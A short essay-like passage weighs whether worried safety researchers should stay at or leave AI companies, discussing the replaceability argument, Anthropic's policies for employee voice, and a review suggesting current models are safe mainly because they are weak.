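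Safety researchers who stay at an AI company often say that someone less careful would take their place. Their employers use the same argument to justify racing. The researchers' version has the same weakness, since it gives every worried researcher a reason to stay however badly the company behaves. The company replaces a single researcher who leaves, but customers, regulators and the remaining staff would notice if most of a safety team left in the same month.

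Staying at an AI company is more useful for a worried employee if the company listens to her. Under its policy, Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, takes anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These measures make it easier for employees to speak up, but they aren't evidence that anyone acts on what employees say. To judge whether staying is useful, an employee could ask what she has changed in the past year that a replacement would not have.

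The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues can support either leaving or staying for safety staff at AI companies. If the models are safe mainly because they are still too weak to do great harm, safety staff would reduce protection only a little by leaving now. But the models will get stronger, and the people who work on safeguards this year will largely determine how good those safeguards are when they are needed.
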